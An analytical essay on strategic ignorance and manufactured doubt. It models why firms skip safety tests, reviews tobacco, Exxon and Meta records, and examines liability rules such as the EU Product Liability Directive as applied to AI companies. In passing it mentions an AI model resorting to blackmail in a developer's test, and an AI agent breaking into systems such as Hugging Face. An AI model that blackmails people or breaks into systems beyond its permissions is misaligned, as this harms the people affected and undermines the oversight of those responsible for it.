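The company saves 5 by not testing, and the people it might harm lose 14 on average. This is strategic ignorance, which means choosing not to find something out because knowing it would be costly.

The company avoids testing because it would have to act on the result, and the price of the test has little to do with it. If the test were free, testing would still cost the company 10, while not testing would cost 6. Better and cheaper tools for looking inside models, such as those Google DeepMind gave away in 2025, would therefore not change its decision.

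The company would test if it had to pay for all the harm regardless of what it knew, because not testing would then cost 0.2 × 100 = 20, while testing would cost 11. It would also test if an ignorant company had to pay any share of the harm above 55 per cent, the point at which both choices cost 11. Real liability rules are more complicated than a flat discount, and some of them punish a failure to investigate.

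The company could instead run the test and hide the result. That would cost 7 even if the secret never came out, which is more than not testing would cost, and it would be a good deal riskier because it would leave a document for somebody to find. Rules against lying don't help much, because a company that hasn't run the test is telling the truth when it says "we did not know". It would be false to say "nobody could have known", since a test costing 1 would have found the flaw.

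### Experiments on people who avoid knowing

The company in this example avoids the test to save money. People also avoid inconvenient facts when no court or customer will hold those facts against them. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007), Dana, Weber and Kuang had participants choose how to split money with a stranger. Option A gave the chooser $6 and the stranger $1, and option B gave them $5 each. When participants could see all the payoffs, 74 per cent chose B.

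Other participants knew only their own payments. The stranger's payments were equally likely to be as above or reversed, with A giving the stranger $5 and B giving $1. Participants could click a button to find out for free. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann 2013) reports that 44 per cent did not click, and 86 per cent of those took the extra dollar. Among all participants whose interests did conflict with the stranger's, the share who chose the fair split fell to 37 per cent.

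Clicking a button takes a little effort, and people tend to stick with the default, so either might explain the original result. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a follow-up with the same main title, removed both problems by making participants open one of two folders, only one of which revealed the stranger's payments. They also designed the experiment so that they could not know who had chosen what. The share of fair splits fell from 78 per cent to 22. Only 27 people made choices, so the exact percentages don't mean much, but the direction is the same as in the original study.

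Later work confirms the effect but suggests it is smaller. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu and colleagues, 2023) pooled results from 6,531 participants, 40 per cent of whom avoided the information. Generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the facts than when they were given them, less than half the drop in the original experiment. *Wilfully ignoring inconvenient information decreases prosociality across diverse cultures* (Molho, 2025) describes an experiment with 7,978 people in 20 countries. In every country, people chose less generously when they could avoid knowing. Telling participants that everyone else in the study would see their choices made almost no difference, although strangers are probably not the audience people worry about most.

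The share of people who avoid the information varies widely. Zachary Grossman and Tony Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, report a range of 16 to 73 per cent across 14 studies, and 45 per cent overall. In one experiment they describe, ignorance fell sharply when participants would see the information unless they chose not to, though some studies, including one in Norway, found no effect. The drop suggests that a company's routines matter. If every model goes through standard tests before release, someone who wants to avoid the results has to decide to skip the tests, which is harder to do without noticing than never ordering them.

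It isn't clear why people don't look. Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people who choose fairly do so mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Spiekermann suggests that some people sincerely think they have less of a duty to be fair when they are unsure of the consequences. Grossman and Hua add that a sizeable part of the ignorance may be inattention. Any of these could explain why a manager never orders a test. The experiments involve individuals and a few dollars, so they make strategic ignorance at an AI company more plausible but don't show that it happens there.

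Spiekermann also describes an experiment that is closer to Dye's model, because the people in it could exploit someone else's ignorance, though few did. The economists Ockenfels and Werner asked 701 members of the public, through a German newspaper's website, how they would share either 1,000 or 3,000 euros with a stranger. If the stranger would not learn which sum it was, 7.6 per cent of choosers gave exactly 500 euros out of the 3,000, which would look like a fair half of the smaller sum. If the stranger would find out, 2.6 per cent did.

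### Telling customers one thing and courts another

The sellers in Grossman's and Dye's models can keep quiet but can't lie. Many of the claims companies make about how well they understand AI, however, cost nothing to make and are hard to check. Economists call such claims cheap talk, and Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of it in 1982.

Suppose that a company's understanding of its system is a number x between 0 and 1, again with every value equally likely, and that a listener tries to estimate it. The company would like the estimate to be somewhat too high, at x + b, where b measures how far its interests differ from the listener's. The listener can't take a precise figure at face value, because the company would always add a little. Vaguer statements can still be believable. Let the company say either "poorly understood" or "well understood", with the dividing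 line at a. A listener who hears "poorly" estimates a/2, the middle of the lower range, and one who hears "well" estimates (1 + a)/2. A company exactly on the line has to be indifferent between the two, so the estimate it would like, a + b, must lie halfway between them:

a + b = ½ × [a/2 + (1 + a)/2]

a = ½ − 2b

If b is 0.1, the line is at 0.3, and companies below it truthfully say "poorly understood". They would like to look slightly better than they are, but saying "well understood" would raise the listener's estimate to 0.65, which is more than they want. When b reaches 0.25, the line reaches zero, so every company says "well understood" and the listener learns nothing. The same happens if companies want to look as good as possible, with no limit on how far they would exaggerate.

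The sign of b depends on the audience. A company that wants a hospital's business wants to seem to understand its system better than it does, so b might be 0.3. When a patient sues, it wants to seem to understand the system less well than it does, and b might be −0.3. If the company speaks to each privately, neither the hospital nor the court can learn anything from what it says. If it must make a single statement to both, and cares about them equally, the two biases cancel out, and in the simplest version of the model the company does best by telling the truth. This only works if each audience hears what the company told the other, and hospital buyers rarely read court filings.

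A company can be penalized for lying to customers in a contract or to a court under oath, but only if the claim is definite enough to disprove, and a claim that a system is "understood" seldom is. Two statements that seem to conflict may also both be true, if one is about explaining a past output and the other is about predicting new ones. To prove that a company contradicted itself, someone would have to show that it meant the same kind of understanding both times.

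### Reputation, leaks and sincere belief

Smith cites a study of company forecasts in which managers disclosed bad news more often than these standard models could explain. He suggests that managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or may worry that investors will sue them for staying silent. AI companies also disclose bad news. Anthropic reported that its own model, Claude Opus 4, had resorted to blackmail in a test, although if Salvaggio is right that mystery sells, this may not have been bad news for the company.

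The models also treat a company as a single mind, when in fact it consists of many people, some of whom talk. In the testing example, suppose there is a probability r that an employee's warning will come to light after the harm, and that the company must then pay in full. Not testing now costs

0.2 × 100 × [0.3 × (1 − r) + r] = 6 + 14r

This is more than 11, the cost of testing, once r is above about 0.36. So a company has much more reason to test when its engineers write down their worries and can expect protection if they speak up, but it also has a reason to discourage them from writing anything down.

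Knowledge gets lost inside companies without anybody planning it. An engineer may know that a model does badly on elderly patients, while the head of communications has never heard of the problem and sincerely believes that no one can predict what such systems will do. If she says so in public, she protects the company's silence as much as a liar would, and probably more convincingly, because she can honestly deny hiding anything.

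## Manufactured doubt in tobacco, oil and social media

Finding out whether others in a company knew better than its head of communications requires reading its files, which outsiders rarely get to do. They have been able to read files from the cigarette makers, Exxon, and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In each case, people inside the company wrote things that are hard to reconcile with its public statements.

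Manufactured doubt is uncertainty that a party promotes in public while its own evidence points to a firmer conclusion. Doubt that a company really holds doesn't count. The dates therefore matter, because a company can be honestly unsure at first and only pretending to be unsure fifteen years later.

### Tobacco

On 4 January 1954 a full-page advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" appeared in 448 newspapers in 258 American cities. It reached an estimated 43 million people, about a quarter of the population. Fourteen companies and associations of growers and warehouses signed it, among them Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and Brown & Williamson. The public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, which the companies' heads had called in a few weeks earlier, helped write it. Scientists had just reported that cigarette tar painted on the skin of mice produced tumours. The signatories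 replied that such experiments were not conclusive, said they believed their products were not harmful to health, and promised to pay for research.

In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the published studies and concluded that they tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. An executive in January 1954 could perhaps still have honestly doubted this, because it was one employee's reading of other people's work. Such doubt was harder to defend by 1958, when three scientists from the British tobacco industry toured American companies and laboratories and reported that all but one of the people they had met believed that smoking causes lung cancer.

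In 1969, five years after the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, someone at Brown & Williamson wrote in a strategy memo that "Doubt is our product". The writer called doubt the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind, and a way to establish a controversy.

Most of this stayed in the companies' files for decades. In 1994 Stanton Glantz, a professor in San Francisco, received about 4,000 pages of Brown & Williamson papers that a paralegal had copied. In 1998 settlements with American states required the companies to release millions more. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public about the dangers of smoking for about fifty years.

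### Oil

Exxon's scientists began warning its managers about carbon dioxide in 1977. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, 2023) compares the temperature forecasts that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures later recorded. Between 63 and 83 per cent of the forecasts proved accurate, depending on the method of comparison. The average forecast was 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, which is close to what happened.

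Supran and his co-authors also gave each forecast a skill score, where 100 per cent is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming that the climate would not warm. Exxon's forecasts averaged 72 per cent. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent.

In public the company sounded much less sure. Its chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an audience in Beijing in 1997 that the earth was cooler than twenty years before. In 2000 the company, by then ExxonMobil, ran a paid newspaper piece headed "Unsettled Science". Supran and Oreskes had measured the gap in a 2017 study. About 80 per cent of the internal documents they examined acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people. Only 12 per cent of the company's paid newspaper pieces did so, while 81 per cent expressed doubt.

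Journalists at InsideClimate News and the Los Angeles Times brought the internal documents to wide attention in 2015. ExxonMobil responded that its critics had quoted selectively and that its scientists had published their research in journals. The second point is largely true, and in this respect Exxon differs from the cigarette makers. University and government scientists were making similar forecasts, so Exxon wasn't hiding knowledge that nobody else had.

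The comparison shows that Exxon's scientists understood the subject about as well as anyone alive, which makes it hard to believe that the company's advertisements reflected the best information it had. It doesn't prove that anyone at Exxon was certain of the forecast in 1982, since the forecast's accuracy only became clear decades later.

### Social media

In March 2021 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Congress that research he had seen suggested social apps could benefit mental health. That autumn the Wall Street Journal published internal documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had taken from the company. Instagram's researchers had written on a 2019 slide that the app made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already felt bad about their bodies. It added that more of the girls who were struggling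 felt that Instagram helped than felt that it hurt on 11 of the 12 problems in the survey. Both sides relied on teenagers' self-reports, which are weak evidence of cause and effect.

In November 2025, Reuters reported stronger evidence from a court filing by people suing Meta. According to the filing, people who stopped using Facebook for a week in a 2020 Meta experiment felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and Meta then ended the project without publishing the results. Meta said it stopped because the method was flawed.

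More documents followed in late October 2026. Meta had often copied its lawyers into sensitive discussions, which can entitle a company to withhold those discussions from a court. Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* reports that the lawyers suing Meta complained of a "culture of privilege abuse". Their evidence included a set of Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the abbreviation used to log withheld documents. A judge ordered Meta to review its privilege claims on 300 documents again.

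Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher of science at the University of California, Irvine, studies how industries influence research. Her *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco* (2026) reports complaints from Meta's own researchers that the company's lawyers were stopping them from studying young people's mental health on its platforms. One researcher asked whether the lawyers would approve a study that "only included questions about social support/positive outcomes". O'Connor writes that staff also planned to work with the National Academies of Sciences, which advise the US government, on a review of social media and young people. They hoped to "get credit" for proposing the review and to "greatly shape the nature of the questions". If that failed, they would try another group and "ensure product feature evaluations are excluded".

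Meta had set a goal to get academics to "disavow" and "turn against" Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist whose book *The Anxious Generation* blames smartphones and social media for a rise in mental illness among teenagers, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. Auerbach (2026), in *Meta’s Jonathan Haidt ‘smear campaign’ is Big Tech overreach*, points out that the people in the meeting belonged to a research team, not the company's top leadership, although one of them, Curtiss Cobb, was a vice president. Cobb appears to have asked how to "enrage" academics, since Meta could not co-opt them.

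A senior data analyst at Meta told a Tennessee jury that the company should keep its user research internal, because he had seen in a famous leak how such research could be "misinterpreted and misrepresented" (Law360, *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*). The argument has some merit, given how the one-in-three figure spread. But a company worried about misinterpretation could publish its data and methods along with the results, and that worry doesn't explain why lawyers would block a study before it had any results.

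In August 2026 a judge approved a $17.1 billion settlement between Meta and 29 states, which had accused the company of hiding harms to young people (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). In *An Open Letter to TikTok and YouTube* (2026), Meta presented the agreement as building on "longstanding efforts to empower parents and support teens". Companies settle for many reasons, so the sum is weak evidence of who knew what.

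During that trial, the states showed that Instagram's in-house lawyers had removed data from a presentation on teenagers' safety to reduce the chief executive's "litigation exposure risk". Law360's *'News To Me'* reports that he told the court "this is all news to me". If he was telling the truth, he is a real example of a leader who can honestly deny knowing something because others in the company kept it from him.

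It is harder to say whether Meta manufactured doubt as the cigarette makers did, because the science is less settled. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at O'Connor's university, had criticised Haidt's book in *Nature*, and after the documents came out, people suggested that Meta had paid her. In *No. I was not paid to critique the Anxious Generation*, Odgers (2026) replied that Meta does not fund her research and has never approached her about what to say. She quotes the National Academies, which found "small effects and weak associations" between social media and health.

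Meta hoped to shape this body's questions, but O'Connor describes only a plan to influence the committee, which isn't evidence that the committee gave way. Heer (2026), in *Meta Executives Met to ‘Get the Academic Community to Disavow’ Jonathan Haidt*, looked through the notes and found no direct reference to Odgers. Someone in the meeting hoped to have "Gellman", presumably the statistician Andrew Gelman, write a hostile piece. Gelman says that Meta never contacted him about Haidt. Heer concludes that Meta may have tried to sway academics and that Haidt may still be wrong, but that the first possibility will now make the second very hard to discuss.

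If Meta's lawyers stopped the people with the best data from studying the question, the public evidence is weaker than it could have been, and "small effects and weak associations" describes only the studies that researchers were able to do. The documents O'Connor describes are therefore better evidence that Meta practiced strategic ignorance than that it reached a firm conclusion and concealed it.

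### The techniques

In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) describe how companies can distort a field of research, mostly without fraud. The crudest way is to suppress results. Asbestos companies were among the first to notice lung disease, because their own workers had it, but they didn't disclose it. A technology company collects data on its users by running its product, so it may find evidence of harm without looking for it. Its scientists usually sign non-disclosure agreements and need permission to publish. Four Meta employees told Congress that the company had deleted evidence of risks to children using its virtual-reality headsets. Meta said any deletions would have been to protect the privacy of minors.

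A company can hide unfavorable results and still publish favorable ones. Meta has published research suggesting that Facebook helps people to grieve, live longer and vote, all of which may be true. Facebook employees also reported that hate speech fell after the company banned several important accounts, but the bans came during a surge in 2020 that then subsided on other platforms too. Bak-Coleman and his co-authors know of no paper in which Facebook describes an intervention that failed, so outsiders can't tell how many it tried before this one.

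A study's design can also bias its result. In one paper on well-being, Meta's researchers counted a benefit as real if chance alone would produce a result that large less than 10 per cent of the time. A study of the 2020 election, done with outside academics, was stricter. It found 2.6 per cent fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, a result that chance would produce only 1.5 per cent of the time. After the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested, that probability rose to 7.6 per cent, and they reported no significant effect. The correction is good practice, but a finding of harm had to meet a stricter standard than a finding of benefit.

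In many experiments on social media, researchers ask people to give it up for a few weeks. If harm builds up over years, a short break may not undo it, in which case the study will find little effect.

Some accurate research can distract from a product's harms. Tobacco companies promoted research linking lung cancer to asbestos, which does cause it. Coca-Cola has funded research into obesity and lack of exercise. Facebook argued in its own study that its users' choices did more than its algorithm to polarise them.

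Outsiders could check such claims if they had the data. Most social media companies gave researchers generous access in the mid-2010s, but Twitter ended free access in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers had used to track what spread on Facebook.

Industrial selection is the hardest technique to object to, because no one involved has to do anything wrong. A company funds researchers whose work already tends to favour it and does not interfere. Suppose ten laboratories study a product, each publishing one paper a year. Five run short studies and find no harm, while the other five run long studies and find harm. The company then pays for each of the first five to publish three more papers a year. The share of papers that find no harm rises from 50 to 80 per cent, though no scientist has changed their mind or methods. The funded researchers also gain promotions and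 later train students in the same methods.

### How honest studies can mislead a policymaker

James Weatherall, O'Connor and Justin Bruner modelled a similar kind of selection in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2020), in which a propagandist chooses among finished studies. Scientists want to know which of two actions works better. Everyone knows that one succeeds half the time. The other is slightly better, but nobody is sure of that at the outset. The scientists try it, share their results and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. A policymaker runs no experiments and learns from what others report. The propagandist sees every study and passes on only those that happened to favour the worse action.

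To put numbers on this, suppose half the people who use some product stay healthy. If the product is harmful, 55 per cent of those who avoid it stay healthy, and if it is beneficial, 45 per cent do. A policymaker who hears of a study of people who avoid it should update like this:

odds of harm afterwards = odds before × (0.55 ÷ 0.45)^(number healthy − number ill)

Suppose a product is harmful. In a study of ten people who avoid it, chance will still leave four or fewer healthy about 26 per cent of the time, so a propagandist with a hundred such studies has around 26 to choose from. If he sends a policymaker ten in which four people stayed healthy and six fell ill, her belief that the product is harmful drops from 50 per cent to just under 2. If she also hears of ten typical studies directly from scientists, her belief recovers only to about 12 per cent. Every study she has read is genuine,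 and the scientists, who see all hundred, are almost sure that the product is harmful.

Larger studies make this much harder. With a hundred people in each, about 13 per cent of studies would point the wrong way, and with a thousand people, fewer than one in a thousand would. A propagandist who funds his own research should therefore buy many small studies and few large ones.

The policymaker in the model treats each result as if it had reached her by chance, unlike the wary buyer in Milgrom's model. Real officials are somewhere between the two.

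### Who has ties to the companies

In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined industry ties in 295 articles on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records to see whether each of the 1,210 authors had been funded by, worked for or collaborated with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They counted an article as tied to industry if at least one author had such a link within the three to five years for which the journal asks authors to declare interests.

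The researchers found ties for 49 per cent of the articles, but a reader could have identified ties in only 20 per cent from the articles themselves. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had ties. About a third of the academic editors had ties, as did 30 per cent of the reviewers whose names were public. Including an estimate for anonymous reviewers, the researchers calculated that about 80 per cent of articles had a tie somewhere in their writing or evaluation. The share may be higher, because when they checked editors' CVs, they found that public records had revealed only 14 per cent of the years in which a company funded an editor.

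An article counts as having a tie if any of its authors has one. Most articles have several authors, and only 21 per cent of authors had a tie. A tie may be a large grant or a single paper on another subject written with a Google employee. A tenth of the authors received 79 per cent of the support.

The study gives some support to the worry about distraction. Articles with ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, which tends to examine users, and unusually rare in research on how platforms behave as systems. In research on mental health, the subject of the dispute over Haidt, they were about as common as elsewhere. The study did not establish that funding caused this pattern. Companies may have steered researchers towards studying users, or researchers who study users may have more reason to ask companies for help. Articles with ties also got roughly twice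 as much attention as the others, possibly because their authors had better data.

O'Connor says the research provoked "big feelings", often among academics whom technology companies fund or work with. They objected that social media isn't harmful in the way tobacco is, that their friends at Meta are good people and good researchers, and that she and her colleagues were being polemical. The researchers at Meta may well be good, but industrial selection works even with good researchers. The objection about harm applies more to the title of O'Connor's post than to the study, whose figures would be the same if social media were harmless. The critics' ties to industry don't refute their objections, just as Meta's plans don't refute Odgers.

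Suspicion harms people who did nothing to earn it. boyd (2026), in *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt*, writes that people repeatedly accuse scholars in her field of being corporate shills when their findings are politically inconvenient. Better disclosure would help those with no corporate ties, because they could point to a record that others trusted.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

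Comparisons with tobacco are so forceful that they can mislead. *Why comparing social media and tobacco misses the point*, from ASH, a British charity that campaigns against smoking, notes that tobacco kills nearly two-thirds of its long-term users, and that politicians who draw the comparison are often talking about companies' tactics. With AI too, whether companies behave like cigarette makers is a separate question from whether chatbots are as dangerous as cigarettes.

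Control of the data carries over most clearly to AI. An AI company has the usage logs, the unreleased models and the results of tests that nobody else can run, and it decides which of them to publish. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues include AI in their warning, and say Google fired the researcher Timnit Gebru after she refused to retract work on the problems of large language models. Google said she had resigned. AI companies also fund academics, which makes industrial selection possible.

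Cigarette makers claimed not to know whether their product caused cancer when their own scientists believed that it did. AI companies' claims of ignorance are different, at least when they concern how the models work. When a company says it can't explain how a frontier model reaches its more complicated decisions, outside researchers who have taken open-weight models apart mostly agree. No document made public so far suggests that any company privately has such an explanation. Doubt about how a model works also tends to alarm people, whereas smokers were reassured by doubt about cancer.

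Yet the tobacco industry also benefited from ignorance of mechanism. For decades its spokesmen argued that statistics could not prove that smoking caused cancer, because nobody had shown how it did so. They were right that the biology was unsettled. Researchers did not show until 1996 that a chemical in smoke damages a particular gene at the same places where lung tumours carry mutations. But by then doctors had known for more than thirty years that smokers died of lung cancer far more often than other people, which was enough to warn smokers. An AI company asked for its system's error rate could similarly answer that nobody knows how the system works. People campaigning to delay rules can also cite gaps in the science as a reason to wait.

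AI companies have also published findings that a cigarette company would have kept secret, such as Anthropic's blackmail test and OpenAI's report on the break-in at Hugging Face. This counts in their favour, though a company can publish some alarming results and withhold others. OpenAI's report also counts for less because Hugging Face might have disclosed the break-in first.

Evidence about smoking piled up until doubt became absurd, because a cigarette in 1980 was much like one in 1955. AI companies replace their models every few months, so by the time independent researchers have studied one, its maker can say, perhaps correctly, that the problem belonged to an older version. An AI company would therefore have less need to manufacture doubt than the tobacco companies had, because the evidence against any one model would go out of date by itself.

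Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether they have a memo like Brown & Williamson's. None has surfaced, but this is only slightly reassuring, because the public waited some forty years after the Frank Statement to read most of the tobacco industry's files, and nearly as long to read about the first warnings at Exxon.

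## How liability law rewards or punishes not knowing

Many of the tobacco and Meta documents are public because somebody sued. Lawsuits also influence what companies try to find out. Courts often have to decide what a company knew, or could have known, before they decide what it must pay. Whether "nobody could have known" is a valid defense depends on the rule the court applies.

### What a careful company should have known

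A person harmed by a product can usually sue its maker for negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand wrote the test as an inequality. Someone who skips a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is how bad the harm would be.

A company that has never looked for a danger may sincerely put the probability of harm, P, near zero. If courts accepted that figure, companies would have little reason to look, so courts ask what a reasonable company would have known. The duty to warn customers also covers dangers that the maker either knew or should have known about.

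An American appeals court applied a demanding version of this standard in 1973. Clarence Borel had installed asbestos insulation for 33 years and died of the diseases it caused. The manufacturers said they could not have foreseen the danger to workers like him. The court held them to the knowledge of an expert in their field. It expected them to keep up with the science and test their own products, so a company under this standard can't defend itself by saying it never looked for the danger.

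Even so, a company can benefit from not knowing. The injured person has to show what a proper test would have found, and if nobody ran the test, she has no result to cite. She must also persuade the court that a reasonable company would have run it, which is harder, though not impossible, if no competitor does. In 1932 Hand found tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, which would have warned them of a storm, although few tugs had them. In many American states, a company may also have to pay punitive damages on top of compensation if it knew of a danger and ignored it, but not if it was merely careless. That is why the ignorant company in the earlier testing example expected to pay for only part of the harm.

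Not understanding how a model works is usually a poor defence to negligence, because courts generally ask whether a company could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. For example, a developer could have foreseen that an agent with hacking skills and internet access might break into something, even if the developer had no way to predict which website it would be.

### Europe's new rules on defective products

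Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), an injured person has to prove that a software product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but no longer that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. The directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 (the date was 9 December until a correction in May 2026). Older products stay under rules from 1985, and lawyers never settled whether those rules covered software.

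Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property or lost private data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that this excludes money lost by an AI agent. It also excludes claims by applicants whom a lender's model wrongly turned down.

One defence in the directive favours a company that argues that its AI system is opaque. The maker escapes liability if it proves that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. To support this defence, the company could call as a witness any respected scientist who has described AI models as black boxes.

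The defence is harder to use than it looks, partly because the standard is "objective", so a company's own ignorance is no excuse. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the same defence in the 1985 rules depended on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. The court's adviser said a European manufacturer could hardly be expected to know about a study published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal. By the same reasoning, findings that one AI company keeps secret probably wouldn't count against another. If so, the defence becomes easier for all AI companies to use as they keep more of their findings secret.

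The company must also show that nobody could have discovered the defect, which is different from showing that nobody could explain it. Suppose a diagnostic model misses tumours in elderly patients. Perhaps nobody can say what in the network causes this, but anyone with enough scans of elderly patients could have discovered the problem.

An English judge went further in 2001, in a case under the 1985 rules about people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. The blood authorities had known that some blood carried the virus but could not tell which. The judge ruled that the defence does not cover a known risk, even one that nobody can detect in a particular bag. AI companies regularly warn that their models make things up and sometimes behave unexpectedly. On the judge's reasoning, these warnings would make it difficult to argue later that such failures could not have been discovered.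 Courts in the EU don't have to follow his ruling, though, and a judge might think that "it sometimes behaves unexpectedly" is too vague to count as knowledge of a risk.

If a company can still update its software after release, the directive also takes account of what researchers learn while the company keeps that control, so ignorance at the time of release may not protect it for long.

### How a claimant can turn opacity against the company

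The directive counters deliberate secrecy by letting courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence at the request of a claimant who has shown that her case is plausible. The court must keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which should help claimants who could not read a raw log. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

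Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a client alert from an international law firm, warns that in many EU countries messages to and from a company's in-house lawyers are not privileged. Copying those lawyers into a sensitive discussion, as Meta often did, would be much less useful there.

Still, a court can only order a company to produce evidence that it has, so a company that never ran a test has no result to produce. For that company, the directive's rule on complexity is the greater threat. The court must presume a defect, the link between the defect and the damage, or both, if the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving her case, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that what she alleges is likely. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.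 The company may try to rebut the presumption.

Suppose the patient with the missed tumour sues, and the company tells the court that nobody can explain the model's decisions. The company has more or less conceded that proof would be excessively difficult for her. If she can show that a defect is likely, perhaps from the model's poor record with patients of her age, the court presumes one. The company then has to use test results and logs to show that the model was sound. It can also argue that the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, but it has to prove that no available test would have revealed it. It has some chance of doing this if it tested thoroughly, but it will struggle to persuade a judge that tests it never ran would have found nothing.

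So a company may need to know a great deal about its model to benefit from arguing that nobody could have known more. No court has yet applied the new rules to an AI system, and their effect will depend heavily on how readily judges find proof "excessively" difficult.

### Differences between countries

How much a company gains by pleading opacity will also depend on where the patient lives, because the directive lets countries, within limits, drop the state-of-knowledge defence. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for everything except genetically engineered products. Hungary restricts it for medicines. Finland and Sweden have also drafted a looser test than "excessive difficulties", though it isn't clear that the directive allows this. An AI company that tells a Finnish court that its model cannot be understood therefore has little to gain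 and may help the claimant prove her case.

The directive doesn't take full effect until each country puts it into national law, which must happen by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by August. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no visible progress. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, while Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December. An injured person generally can't rely on a directive against a private company until her country has acted, so companies in the slower countries may benefit from the old rules for longer.

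### Lenders who can't explain a refusal

Under American credit law, a lender that refuses someone credit must tell them the specific, principal reasons. In Circular 2022-03, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, concluded that a lender may not use a model for decisions that require an explanation if the model is too complex for the lender to identify those reasons. It also concluded that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence.

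The rule makes opaque models more expensive to use, even before anyone has proved harm, because a lender has to pay for a way to explain them. The lender can instead choose a simpler model. The bureau warned that lenders who rely on approximate explanations, such as those LIME gives, must be able to check their accuracy, so a lender can't simply print the first four reasons an explanation tool suggests. The lender has to know why the model refused a particular applicant, but doesn't have to understand the model's whole mechanism.

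A circular is only guidance, and the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. Such withdrawals don't affect the duty to give reasons, which comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it. Neither contains an exception for complicated models. The bureau may be less eager to pursue lenders than it was in 2022, but applicants can also sue under the Act themselves.

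### Penalties for claiming too much

Companies that overstate how well they understand their AI systems can break the law on deception. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision, without proving that the company meant to deceive. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim when it makes it. Not knowing whether the claim is true is no defence, because the company could have chosen not to make it. A company that advertises 99 per cent accuracy without having measured it breaks this rule, even if a later measurement confirms the figure.

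Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals an AI product that summarised patients' conditions and treatment. At least four large Texas hospitals had been giving the product their patients' data. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000 (a hallucination is something the model made up). The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated under the state's deceptive trade practices law and concluded that the figures were probably inaccurate.

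A rate that low is very hard to establish. If a model makes a severe error once in 100,000 summaries, the chance of seeing none in n summaries is about e^(−n/100,000). To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000, someone would have to decide what counts as a severe error, then check about 300,000 summaries and find none.

Pieces settled in September 2024, denying wrongdoing and paying no fine. It agreed that for five years, whenever it advertised such a figure, it would disclose what the figure meant and how it had calculated it. This was a mild outcome for a claim about medical records, but those disclosures allow a hospital to judge the number for itself, which it could not do from the advertisement.

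In 2026 the FTC demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that later in October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

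A demand for documents isn't a finding that anyone broke the law, but it could show whether the companies' public statements about their safeguards matched what their staff were writing. The public could learn this decades sooner than it did about tobacco companies. However, both companies have published unflattering reports about their own models, and they may publish fewer if the main result of candour is a subpoena.

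Deception law is also one-sided, mostly protecting customers from claims that make a product look better than it is. A company that exaggerates its ignorance in court isn't advertising, and it will rarely face a penalty unless it lies about a definite fact.

### Why lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers

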